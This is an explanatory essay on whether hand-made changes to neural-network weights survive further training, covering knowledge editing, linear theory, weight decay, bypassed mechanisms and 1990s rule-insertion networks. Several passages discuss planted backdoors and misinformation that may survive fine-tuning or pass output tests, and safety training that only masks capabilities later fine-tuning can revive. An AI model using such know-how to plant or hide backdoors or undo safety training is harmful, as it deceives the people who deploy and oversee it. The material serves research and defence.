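# Do hand-made changes to a neural network's weights survive further training?

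## What does it mean for a hand-made weight change to survive training?

A neural network is a computer program made of simple units, or neurons, which pass signals along connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number, usually called its "weight" (Scientific American, *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Keep Learning*), and the program's behaviour depends on these weights. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them, too many to set by hand, so an automatic procedure sets them by making repeated small corrections on examples.

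People sometimes change a network's weights directly. They write in a rule they already know, copy in a part from another network, overwrite an outdated fact or remove something harmful. The network then often goes through more training, which adjusts the hand-made weights along with all the others. Whether the change survives depends partly on how survival is defined.

### How training sets the weights

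Write θ for the full list of weights and f(x, θ) for the network's output on an input x. Training needs a loss, L(θ), a single number that is high when the outputs are far from the wanted ones. For a language model the loss is usually a measure of how little probability the network gave to the word that in fact came next. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats:

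θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

The step size α is the learning rate. Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025), in *Easing Optimization Paths*, call gradient descent the method of choice for training large AI systems. The formula applies the same rule to a weight whether an engineer set it by hand or earlier training steps produced it.

Large models are trained in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on a huge, general dataset such as text from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on something narrower, such as questions with example answers. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, use "fine-tuning" only for training on a smaller dataset at a learning rate that is often ten to a thousand times lower than the average in pretraining.

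Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA and DoRA use fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small low-rank additions to them. These additions have few independent directions, so there are few numbers to learn. DoRA also trains the scale of the weights. An edit to the frozen weights can still lose its effect, because the network computes with the sum of the frozen weights and the addition, and the addition can cancel the edit.

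### Four kinds of weight edit

A weight edit is a change that a person or an editing algorithm chooses directly, outside the ordinary training run. Continued training is any later optimisation, whether more pretraining, fine-tuning, or further edits.

The most literal kind of edit is to write an algorithm into the weights. Tracr, a software library, compiles a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Jain and colleagues used it to make a network that could, before any training, count how often one chosen letter occurs in a string.

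People also copy already trained parts into a network. The weights of a small network that has learned a subtask can replace the random starting values of a block in a larger one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a smaller transplant, of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. The experimenters copied the head's weights from a late stage of training into saved copies of the same model from an early stage. The head then computed new outputs from the early model's inputs to it, and each early model switched from disfavouring to favouring the tested answer. The paper distinguishes this transplant from a graft of the head's output on a given prompt. A graft changes what the network computes in one run but does not change the weights, so it is not a weight edit.

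The most direct tests of durability are on edits that rewrite a fact. In an example from Wen and Zhang (2025), *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, the language model GPT-2 XL is given the prompt "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by". Its most likely completion was "Microsoft", with a probability of 0.258. After an editing algorithm changed one layer, the most likely completion was "Apple", with a probability of 0.992. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, count such an edit as successful if the network returns the wanted output for a given input. A good edit also carries over to paraphrases of that input and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. These criteria apply right after the edit. The survey also includes measures of retention, but they check old edits after a series of new ones, not after ordinary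 training.

Finally, an editor can remove a component by deleting neurons or setting their weights to zero. Jain and colleagues did this to small networks that had learned to count one letter and then apparently lost the skill during fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to restore the skill, because fine-tuning had only added a small correction on top of a skill that still worked.

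### Three meanings of survival

Suppose an editor changes a block of weights from W to W + Δ, and further training turns the result into W′. The edit could survive in three senses. The weights could stay the same, with W′ equal or close to W + Δ. The behaviour could stay the same, so that the network still gives the edited answer. Or the mechanism could stay in use, so that the network still reaches its output through the edited part, and disabling that part would change the output. A claim that an edit "persisted" can rest on any of these, and experiments have found cases where one holds without another.

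A hand-made change can stay intact in the weights while its effect on the model's output weakens or disappears. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, rewrote facts in Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, and then fine-tuned only the layers they had not edited. They expected this to protect the edits, but the success rate fell from 96% to 72% with 100 edits, and from 100% to 60.3% with 1,000. An edited layer depends on input from earlier layers and on later layers to turn its output into a word, and training had changed those other layers. The result is not universal, since Wen and Zhang, working with GPT-2 XL, kept more edits when they trained only layers far from the edited one.

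An inserted part can also keep its weights through training without being in use. *Exact Network Surgery* (2026) reports an experiment that added a new block to an existing network as a side branch. The branch's output is multiplied by a gate, a single trainable number. If the gate and the block's output weights both start at zero, each one's gradient is a product that includes the other, so both gradients are exactly zero and neither ever changes. With this start, the block stayed unchanged over 600 training steps and added nothing to the output. The network's loss still fell almost exactly as it did in two comparison runs where the block became active, so a falling loss is not evidence that an inserted part is in use.

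An edited behaviour can survive even when further training is free to change the edited weights. Cheng and colleagues edited 100 facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and then fine-tuned every layer. The edits' success rate fell only from 99.07% to 97.95%, though this doesn't show whether the edited layers still produce those answers or other weights now do. The "edited" behaviour can even appear in a model that nobody has edited. Llama 2 in its original state already passed 20% of the tests for the edits it was about to receive, because those tests only check whether the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one.

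The clearest example of a mechanism that survives a change in behaviour is a hand-built counter. Jain and colleagues compiled a network to count the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings where the two counts always differed by the same amount. Suppose there is always one more *b* than *a*. A network can then get the right answer for *aabbb*, which is 3, by counting the two *a*'s and adding 1. The fine-tuned network appears to have done this, since its outputs matched the new task but it still attended to the *a*'s. Given *aaab*, a network of this sort would answer 4 when the right answer is 1. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper. Wrappers did not always form. With a higher learning rate and strings in which the two counts were unrelated, the attention pattern did change.

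Because outputs can mislead in this way, Jain and colleagues say that a network has a capability if a linear formula applied to the signals at some intermediate layer recovers the right answer, whatever the final output is.

In full-sized language models, the evidence mostly concerns mechanisms that training produced, so it applies to hand-made changes only by analogy. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. They isolated 72 attention heads that matched the whole model's accuracy of 0.66 on this task. Full fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy to 0.82, and the same 72 heads alone then reached 0.72, so they still accounted for most of the model's performance, with some contribution from other heads. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding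 of Alignment Algorithms*, found that GPT-2 medium, after training against toxic language, had kept its toxic capabilities but bypassed them, and that a simple intervention brought the toxicity back. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) sums up the reports so far as fine-tuning that strengthens a mechanism, wraps it or bypasses it, all of which leave the original mechanism in the network.

### What a fair test compares

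Counting the edits that work after training does not show what the training changed, so Cheng and colleagues built four versions of each model: untouched, only fine-tuned, only edited, and edited then fine-tuned.

The comparison has to include the edited model before further training, because many edits never work in the first place. When Cheng and colleagues used one common algorithm to write 1,000 facts from a question-answering set into Llama 2, 51.38% of the edits succeeded before fine-tuning with LoRA and 46.52% after. Most of the failures were there from the start, so looking only at the later figure would make the erosion seem much heavier than it was.

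It also matters to track each edit separately, because a stable success rate can hide edits that failed. Suppose 80 of 100 edits work at first, and after fine-tuning 10 of those 80 have failed while 10 others have begun to work. The success rate is still 80%, but the retention rate, the share of initially successful edits that still work, is 87.5%. Cheng and colleagues report an edit that began to work only after fine-tuning. They tried to change the native language of the writer Symeon of Polotsk from Russian to French, but the edited model still answered "Russian" until it was fine-tuned on unrelated material, after which it answered "French". They suspect that edits made in the same batch had interfered with each other, and that fine-tuning erased some of the interference.

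An unedited model given the same training shows what the training does without any edit. Before editing, Llama 2 passed 20% of the tests. If fine-tuning doesn't change that figure, the edits added 76 percentage points at first (96 minus 20) and 52 after the other layers were trained (72 minus 20). They then kept about 68% of their effect, rather than the 75% you get by dividing the raw scores. Checking whether the figure stays at 20% requires fine-tuning the unedited model and scoring it on the same tests.

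The training data may also contradict an edit, in which case we would expect training to remove it. Wen and Zhang therefore removed every training text that contained a content word used in the prompts or the true answers. "Apple" still dropped out of the model's three most probable answers within two passes through the data. "Intel" became the most probable answer, and "Microsoft" did not come back. They also stopped training every edited model at the same level of performance, so that no editing method faced a harder test because its model had learned less from the new data.

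Edits can also be compared with knowledge the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can damage any knowledge, and if it damages everything equally, edits are not especially fragile. Wen and Zhang tracked 100 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew well and 50 that they rewrote. Editing alone cut accuracy on the untouched facts from 100% to about 80%, and it stayed near 80% after fine-tuning. The rewritten facts generally fared worse, by an amount that varied with the editing method and the training data. This is good evidence that the edits were more fragile, but it doesn't show whether that was because they were inserted by editing or because they were false and so clashed with whatever else the model had learned about their subjects. Inserting new facts that are true would separate these two explanations.

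Claims about mechanisms need their own comparison. Prakash and colleagues compared their 72 heads with random sets of 72 heads, which scored almost zero. Without that check, a reader could suspect that any 72 heads would work as well.

### Who wants an edit to last

For someone correcting an error, an edit that later training erases has failed. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) set out to fix a single mistake quickly without changing the model's other outputs. Their example of a serious mistake is a self-driving car misreading an image. If fine-tuning undoes such repairs, whoever adapts the model to a new task has to make them again.

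Someone cleaning a model that an attacker may have tampered with hopes, by contrast, that further training will remove the edits. Cheng and colleagues point out that editing algorithms can also plant misinformation or a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and that everyone who fine-tunes the tampered model may inherit it. In this case they welcome a steep fall in edit success, and they recommend some training schemes because these remove more edits.

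The two also need different definitions of survival. For the person correcting an error, it is usually enough that the model keeps giving the right answer, however it does so. The person cleaning a model can't rely on a change in the output, because the old behavior may only be suppressed. In some of Jain and colleagues' counting networks, fine-tuning made an old skill disappear from the outputs, but retraining recovered it within 100 to 1,000 steps. A network that had never had the skill needed about 4,500. A backdoor suppressed in this way would pass a test of outputs and could return the next time somebody trained the model.

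## What does gradient descent do to a weight set by hand?

For a linear network, the simplest kind, we can work out exactly what further training does to a hand-set weight. The network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x = w1x1 + w2x2 + …, and its loss is the squared error summed over the training examples. Language models are not linear, but the linear case still shows which parts of an edit can be changed by training on a given set of data, and it gives a baseline for comparison with deeper networks.

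### The nearest solution

Suppose training input xₙ has target yₙ, so the network's error on it is eₙ = w·xₙ − yₙ. The gradient of the loss is then

∇L(w) = 2 Σ eₙxₙ

The gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so each step moves the weights only along a combination of those inputs. If a direction u is at right angles to all of them, so that u·xₙ = 0 for every n, then changing the weights along u has no effect on any training output, and gradient descent never changes them along u. These directions make up the null space of the training inputs, and they always exist when the network has more weights than training examples.

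In that situation many different weight settings fit the data perfectly, and the starting point decides which of them training finds. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, state the rule: if gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to its starting point in ordinary straight-line distance. The proof is short. Call the start w₀, the end point w\*, and any other perfect fit w′. Both w\* and w′ give the same training outputs, so the difference between them lies in the null space. The path from w₀ to w\* is a mixture of training inputs, so it is at right angles to that difference. By Pythagoras,

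‖w′ − w₀‖² = ‖w′ − w\*‖² + ‖w\* − w₀‖²

and w′ must be farther from the start than w\* is.

The consequence for a weight edit is exact. Suppose an editor adds Δ to the starting weights, and we train both the edited and the unedited network on the same data until they fit it. Split Δ into a mixture of training inputs and a remainder in the null space. Training removes the first part completely and doesn't touch the second, so the two finished networks differ by precisely the null-space part of Δ. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes this part as the component that the data have not "seen". (The editing method AlphaEdit uses a null space for the opposite purpose, to keep an edit from disturbing what the model already knows.)

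Gunasekar and colleagues point out that in linear models, the result doesn't depend on the learning rate, provided training converges, or on whether each step uses all the examples or a random few. This is because each example's gradient is a multiple of its input. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) extends the null-space argument to a broad range of losses besides squared error.

In classification with the logistic loss, which is related to the loss that language models use, the weights grow without limit if the data are perfectly separable. This happens because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the data determine the direction of growth. The null-space part of an edit keeps its size but becomes a smaller and smaller share of the weights, so its influence on which class the network picks fades.

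### A network with two weights

Take a network with output w1·x1 + w2·x2 and a single training input, (1,1), with target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. The gradient is the same for both weights, so training changes them by the same amount and their difference stays fixed.

From (0,0), training ends at (1,1). If an editor first sets the weights to (3,0), the output is 3, which is 1 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes 0.2 off each weight and gives (2.8, −0.2). The second takes 0.12 off each, and the error keeps shrinking by 40% a step as the weights approach (2.5, −0.5), where they still differ by 3.

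Both trained networks output 2 on the training input. On the input (1,0), which neither has seen, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.5. Before training, they output 0 and 3 on this input, so training shrank the gap between them from 3 to 1.5, and half of the edit's effect on the unseen input survived. The training data doesn't determine whether 1 or 2.5 is the better answer.

The example also shows that training doesn't correct only the weight that caused the error. The hand-set weight fell by just 0.5, and the other weight fell by the same amount, although it was already correct. The hand-set weight changes even less when there are more weights. If 100 weights all receive an input of 1 and the output is 1 too high because of a single hand-set weight, each weight falls by 0.01. The hand-set weight keeps nearly all of its value, and the changes to the other 99 cancel most of the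 error.

### What weight decay adds

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data are. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999, in addition to making the usual correction. The sum of the two weights barely changes, settling at about 1.995, because the training example pushes it back up. No such correction acts on the difference between the weights, so it shrinks by 0.1% a step, from 3 to about 1.1 after 1,000 steps and 0.15 after 3,000. After 3,000 steps, the output on (1,0) has fallen from 2.5 to about 1.07, close to the 1 that the unedited network gives.

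In a linear model, decay eventually removes all effect of the starting weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, with a small decay penalty, gradient descent ends close to the smallest weights that fit the data, regardless of where it started. This can also undo a deletion. If an editor sets the first weight of the trained network (1,1) to zero, training on the same example first produces (0.5, 1.5). Decay then shrinks the difference between the weights and brings both back to almost 1.

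How long this takes depends on the learning rate multiplied by the decay, so it is slower at the low learning rates used in fine-tuning. If the learning rate in the example were a thousand times lower, 1,000 steps would shrink the difference only from 3 to 2.997. Decay could therefore leave an edit almost unchanged during a short fine-tuning run, even if it would remove the same edit over a long pretraining run.

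The linear case therefore predicts that training will keep the parts of a hand-made change that don't affect the model's output on the training data, and correct the parts that make the output fit the data worse. Weight decay will slowly shrink any part that isn't needed to fit the data. All three effects can occur in a single edit, as they do with the change to (3,0).

Training can also correct an edit only partly. It corrects an error along a given direction at a rate proportional to the average squared size of the inputs in that direction. If this average is a thousand times smaller in one direction than in another, correcting an edit in the weaker direction takes about a thousand times as many steps. Likewise, behaviour tied to rare inputs can outlast training because few updates reach the weights that only those inputs use.

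### Where deep networks depart from the linear picture

Part of the argument also applies to a deep network. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, write the gradient of a layer's weights as a sum of products, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each product combines the signal entering the layer with how the loss responds to the signal leaving it. If a direction is at right angles to all the incoming signals, the gradient along it is zero, just as in the linear network. But this holds only for the current signals, which change as training updates the earlier layers.

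Exact null directions may also be scarce. Ruscio and Thompson measured the signals entering the attention layers of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, and found that 50 of the 2,048 directions carried 30–42% of the signal energy, compared with the 2.4% they would carry if it were spread evenly. An average direction outside those 50 still carries some energy, roughly a twentieth as much as an average one inside. On the linear reasoning, we would therefore expect training to correct an edit there, but slowly.

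An edited weight that receives no gradient can still lose its intended effect if training changes later layers that it shares with other weights. For example, suppose a network outputs v(b1x1 + b2x2), where v, b1 and b2 are all trainable. Both v and b1 start at 1, and an editor has set b2 to 3. The network is then trained on the single input (1,0) with target 2. The second input is zero, so b2 gets no gradient and stays at 3, while v and b1 both rise to about 1.41 to make their product 2. The output on the unseen input (0,1) rises from 3 to 4.24 because b2 is also multiplied by v.

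Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning changes the network's internal features for inputs that resemble the training data, but not for inputs at right angles to it. The final layer adapts to the changed features, so it handles the unchanged ones badly. They found a similar pattern in deep image classifiers. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning scored 85% on images like those in training and 59% on images of a different kind, whereas training only the final layer scored 83% and 66%. Training the final layer first and then the whole network changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning, and scored better on both kinds of image.

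Shared features also make it hard to predict from a dataset's topic what training on it will leave unchanged. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracked features with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal signals into more interpretable components. It kept the autoencoders fixed, so any change in the features came from fine-tuning. Features related to computer code changed under several training objectives that had no explicit programming content. This may help explain why the "Apple" edit in Wen and Zhang's experiment faded even after they removed the texts that shared its content words.

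The optimiser also matters. Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the two-weight network starts at (0,0) and has one training input, (1,2), with target 5, the second weight's gradient is always twice the first's. Gradient descent therefore ends at (1,2) and cannot change the null-space combination 2·w1 − w2, which stays at 0. Adam's rescaling removes the factor of two, so both weights rise equally to about 1.67, and the combination also rises from 0 to about 1.67.

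Ruscio and Thompson observed this kind of spreading in Pythia-410M, another small language model. In the matrices that compute attention, the raw gradient put 7.6 to 10 times as much of its energy into the 50 strongest input directions as a random update would, while Adam's steps put in 3.1 to 5.9 times as much. Adam still favoured the directions that the data exercise most, but it put a larger share of each update into weakly exercised directions than the raw gradient did. They did not test whether edits survive this, but an edit that depends on weakly exercised directions should be less safe under Adam than the linear theory implies. Gunasekar and colleagues show that, for some other optimisers, even the final solution of a linear problem depends on the learning rate.

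Noise from small random batches is harmless in the linear case if some setting of the weights fits every example, because each example's gradient is zero at that solution and the weights stop moving. Text rarely allows a perfect fit, since the same words can have several continuations, so the noise keeps moving the weights after the average loss has levelled off. In a deep network, the directions of these movements change as the internal signals change, so the movements can carry the weights away from the nearest solution, and the linear theorem doesn't limit how far.

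Most of the departures so far make an edit less durable than the linear theory predicts, but units that receive no gradient make it more durable. In *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning*, Zilly, Achille and colleagues study weights that affect the output only through their product. If two such weights are both zero, neither receives a gradient, so both stay at zero, like the gate and block in the network-surgery experiment. Linear regression has no such pairs, because it never multiplies one weight by another.

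An editor can therefore remove a neuron in two ways. Setting only its outgoing weights to zero leaves the neuron active, so those weights still receive a gradient and can grow back. Setting both its incoming and outgoing weights to zero can freeze it. In an image network, Zilly and colleagues set a pair of incoming and outgoing filters to exactly zero, and the pair stayed at zero throughout training. Pairs that began close to zero tended to return to zero under weight decay. Decay also created frozen pairs in ordinary training, but only at higher settings. So decay can erase one hand-made change and preserve another in the same network. However, other neurons can still learn to perform a frozen neuron's function.

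### Bypassing a mechanism instead of deleting it

In the example with 100 weights, training corrected the output but left the cause of the error almost intact. The best-known evidence that something similar happens in language models is the 2024 study of toxicity by Lee and colleagues. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the original model.

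Lee and colleagues first found neurons in GPT-2 medium whose output pushed the model towards toxic words. A neuron's incoming weights determine how strongly it responds to the current signal, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and nontoxic text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet each group of weights, including those of the toxic neurons, pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Small changes across many earlier neurons had shifted the signals so that the toxic neurons responded less.

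Similar weights don't prove that a capability remains, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Switching the neurons back on gave stronger evidence. Multiplying the incoming weights of seven toxic neurons by 10 raised the toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above its original level, without making the text less fluent. In Llama 2, DPO had cut the score from 0.359 to 0.138, and the more effective of two interventions raised it only to 0.244, about half of the way back.

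*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later challenged part of this account. It took four models that had not yet had DPO training and set their toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. If lower activity in these neurons explained the improvement, this change alone should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. It achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

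Most of the effect came from small shifts in activity across the whole network. Around half the neurons moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, but the net effect was a reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the shifts that reduced toxicity, they matched or came close to DPO's result in all four models. They also confirmed that the weights had barely changed, and concluded that training had put a thin mask over the toxic capability. The claim that training worked mainly by quieting a few toxic neurons therefore does not look sound, but the capability itself seems to have survived, at least in GPT-2, where Lee and colleagues could fully revive it.

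Training can also mask behaviour that developers want to keep. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) examined R1 models, which respond less safely to harmful requests after extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Removing neurons associated with reasoning improved safety, but removing random neurons did not, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. This suggests that the safety mechanism was still present and that reasoning activity had been suppressing it. The evidence is weaker than Lee and colleagues' for GPT-2, because a model that reasons poorly may also be worse at carrying out a harmful request.

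When training resumes, it matters whether a capability is absent or only bypassed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, says that safety training often acts like a wrapper over capabilities that later, unrelated fine-tuning can uncover by accident. It contrasts this with a model of 6.9 billion weights whose developers had filtered material on biological threats out of its pretraining data. That model still resisted after 10,000 steps of deliberate fine-tuning on such material. This is what we would expect if relearning is harder when there is no hidden mechanism to uncover, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two cases differ in other ways too.

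Training produced all of these mechanisms, but the linear example suggests why the same could happen to a hand-made one. Once the other weights have cancelled its effect on the training data, the error and its gradient are both zero. The mechanism can then stay in the network until weight decay shrinks it or training on new data changes the weights that cancel it.

### Is "path of least resistance" an explanation?

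An informal explanation for bypassing is that gradient descent follows the path of least resistance, adjusting what surrounds a mechanism because that is easier than taking the mechanism apart. The phrase is exact for a linear network, where training ends at the solution nearest the starting weights. It also describes a single small step in any network, because a step along the negative gradient lowers the loss more than any other step of the same small length. But many such steps need not lead to the nearest solution, so in a deep network the phrase is a hypothesis about where training will end up.

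Training should reuse a mechanism that already does most of a new task, and a network with such a mechanism should learn the task faster than one trained from scratch.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests the second prediction. The experimenters trained networks to add, using a learning rule that let them vary how widely the solution was spread over the neurons. They then retrained the networks to subtract. Subtraction can use the same internal components as addition, combined differently, so an addition mechanism ought to help. A new network took 1,410 epochs, or passes through the data, to learn subtraction. A network with a concentrated addition mechanism took 640, but one with a distributed mechanism took 1,540, no better than starting from scratch.

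Having a related mechanism was therefore not enough by itself. Much of the concentrated network's advantage came from neurons that addition had left nearly unused. The distributed network is a counterexample to "least resistance" if that means reusing whatever is already there. A narrower version, in which training is fast when a network has both a related mechanism and spare neurons, fits the results better. But this version was based on those results, so it needs a new test before it counts as a successful prediction.

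Measuring resistance, or saying which solution is nearest to the starting weights, also requires choosing a measure of distance, because straight-line distance depends on how the network represents its weights. If the two-weight network, with its single training input (1,1) and target 2, starts at (3,1), ordinary gradient descent preserves the difference between the weights and ends at (2,0). If each weight is instead stored as the square of another number, and those numbers are trained in very small steps, each weight changes in proportion to its own size. Training then preserves the ratio of 3 to 1 and ends at (1.5, 0.5), even though the two networks compute the same function at the start and learn from the same example. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) works out which measure replaces ordinary distance for a family of such representations.

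Saying that gradient descent takes the easier path explains nothing if people choose how to measure ease after seeing the result. Some of Jain and colleagues' counting networks kept the old mechanism under a wrapper, while others changed where they attended. We could say that adding a wrapper was easier in the first case and rewriting the mechanism was easier in the second, but that kind of explanation fits any outcome, so we could not have used it to predict which one would occur.

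Lee and colleagues offer a more useful explanation because it can be tested. They noticed that DPO had spread tiny changes over the whole network, while Jain and colleagues' fine-tuning had made localised changes, mostly in the later layers. They conjecture that the difference comes from a term in DPO's loss that discourages the model from straying far from its original behaviour. If so, the difference should disappear without that term, which an experimenter could check by training the same model on the same data with and without it.

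## Does training keep rules and programs that experts write into a network?

In the 1990s, several research groups wrote experts' rules into neural networks and then trained the networks on examples. Mooney and Shavlik, who both took part, later reviewed this work under the name "theory refinement". An expert's rules are often useful but seldom complete, so the researchers wanted training to keep the good rules and repair the bad ones. More recent experiments have started from networks that already solve their task perfectly, so any lasting change in behaviour makes them worse.

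### How a rule becomes weights

One of the early systems, KBANN, turns if-then rules into a network, as Towell and Shavlik explain in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994). Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a connection into that unit. For the rule "A if B and C", KBANN gives both connections a weight of 4 and the unit a bias of −6, a constant that it adds to the weighted inputs:

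z = 4B + 4C − 6, output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

B and C are 1 when true and 0 when false. If both are true, z is 2 and the output is 0.88, which counts as "true". If only one is true, z is −2 and the output is 0.12. If neither is true, the output is about 0.002. For "A if B or C", the weights stay at 4 and the bias becomes −2, so one true condition is enough to give 0.88. A condition that must be false gets a weight of −4.

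Training can move the weights some distance without breaking the rule. With the bias at −6, the unit outputs more than 0.5 only when both conditions hold, provided that each weight is below 6 and the two add up to more than 6. Weights of 3.5 and 5 would work, for example.

KBANN then allows for conditions that the expert may have left out. It connects input features that are missing from the rules, links neighbouring layers with weights of zero, and shifts every weight by a tiny random amount. Training can strengthen these extra connections if the rules need more conditions.

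A network built this way starts with confident answers, and training with the squared-error loss is slow to correct confident mistakes. The gradient at an output a contains the factor a(1 − a). If the output is 0.002 and should be 1, this factor is also about 0.002, so training hardly changes the weights. Towell and Shavlik therefore used the cross-entropy loss, which is closely related to the loss used to train language models. The factor cancels out of its gradient, so a large error at the output produces a large correction.

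They also designed a penalty for moving a weight w away from its hand-set value w₀:

λ Σ (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

Unlike weight decay, this penalty pulls the weights towards the values the rules gave them. Each term levels off at 1, so once a weight is far from its original value, moving it further adds little to the penalty. Towell and Shavlik left the penalty out of the experiments they report, so their results show what happens to the rules without it.

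### What training kept and what it changed

Their main test was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA that come before a gene. They had 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters, and a set of rules from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter has certain patterns at two binding sites, about 10 and 35 positions before the gene starts, and a "conformation" pattern related to the twist of the DNA. The rules were so strict that they matched none of the 53 promoters.

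After training on 80 examples, KBANN misclassified 7.5% of unseen sequences. Towell and Shavlik tested whether the hand-set weights had contributed by training networks with the same units and connections but random starting weights. These made more errors on unseen sequences and took longer to train. The weights set from the rules therefore still made a difference after training, even though the rules alone were useless as a classifier.

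*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) presents a way to read the rules back out of a network after training, to see what has become of them. The method groups the similar weights entering a unit and replaces each with the group's average. It then drops groups that never affect whether the unit is active, readjusts the biases, and rewrites each unit as a rule. Suppose a unit has three incoming weights of 6.1, four of 1.1 and a bias of −11. Two of the large weights add up to 12.2, which is enough to overcome the bias and activate the unit, while one large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The small weights therefore never matter, and the rule is that the unit is active when at least two of the three conditions with large weights are true.

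On the promoter training data, the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time, and they were about as accurate as the network on unseen sequences. They still required both binding sites but no longer included the conformation rules. EITHER, a program that revises rules directly without a network, also removed the conformation rules, so the data probably gave them little support.

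Within the binding sites, training mostly relaxed the rules. One original rule required all six letters of the sequence CTTGAC, while one of the extracted rules requires any three of five letters in nearly the same pattern. Another original rule, which requires TTG, any letter, then CA, was unchanged after training.

This reading assumes that a unit still stands for the same thing after training as before. Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found the meanings usually stable, but they cite earlier work suggesting this may not hold in general. They also describe a counterexample, Katz's system, which adds connections to a rule-based network so that it can skip intermediate steps and answer faster. That network quickly lost its resemblance to the original rules, and nobody could read its corrections back as rules.

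Keeping the rules did not always help. With few training examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's, but with the largest promoter training set the difference was only about four points. On a second DNA task, finding the boundaries of the segments that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein, KBANN's error rate ended about two points higher than the ordinary network's. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from learning a solution very different from the one the rules described. If so, the hand-made weights persisted when changing them more would have reduced the error. Towell and Shavlik also offer an explanation that fits equally well, which is that the rules for this task were sparse and gave the network little to build on.

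### What happened to wrong rules

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, deliberately inserted some wrong rules into recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. A rule for such a network might be "in state 1, if the next symbol is 0, go to state 2". They inserted correct and incorrect rules for a randomly generated grammar, then trained the network on the true grammar. When they extracted a table of states and transitions from the trained network and compared it with the inserted rules, they found that training had preserved the correct rules and repaired the incorrect ones.

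This result is encouraging, but it covers only one grammar and uses a coarse measure. Each transition in the extracted table is scored only by whether it goes to the right state, so the weights behind a "preserved" rule may have changed considerably.

Towell and Shavlik corrupted the promoter rules by increasing amounts. Adding one irrelevant condition for every two original ones did little harm, and the trained network still beat an ordinary network that started without rules. Inverting conditions, so that a required letter became a forbidden one, was much worse. With 30% of the conditions inverted, the network did worse than one that started without rules. One plausible reason is that training can neutralise an irrelevant condition by shrinking one weight, but to correct an inverted condition it has to move the weight through zero and grow it again with the opposite sign.

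Wrong rules can also keep a network from learning the right ones, but training sometimes corrects them. In their 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik used 432 artificial figures described by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In one task, a figure belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. They wrote five faulty versions of this rule into networks. Training corrected all five, and in four cases the rules extracted from the trained network were exactly the true ones.

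Towell and Shavlik also tried a harder task, in which a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Of 15 faulty versions of this rule, seven left the network unable to learn even its training examples. Swapping a single required condition for an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. An ordinary network with random starting weights could learn the task reliably from 47% of the figures, so in these seven cases starting from the expert's rule was worse than starting from random weights. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that the networks would discard the bad rules, but they report that training got stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights raises the loss.

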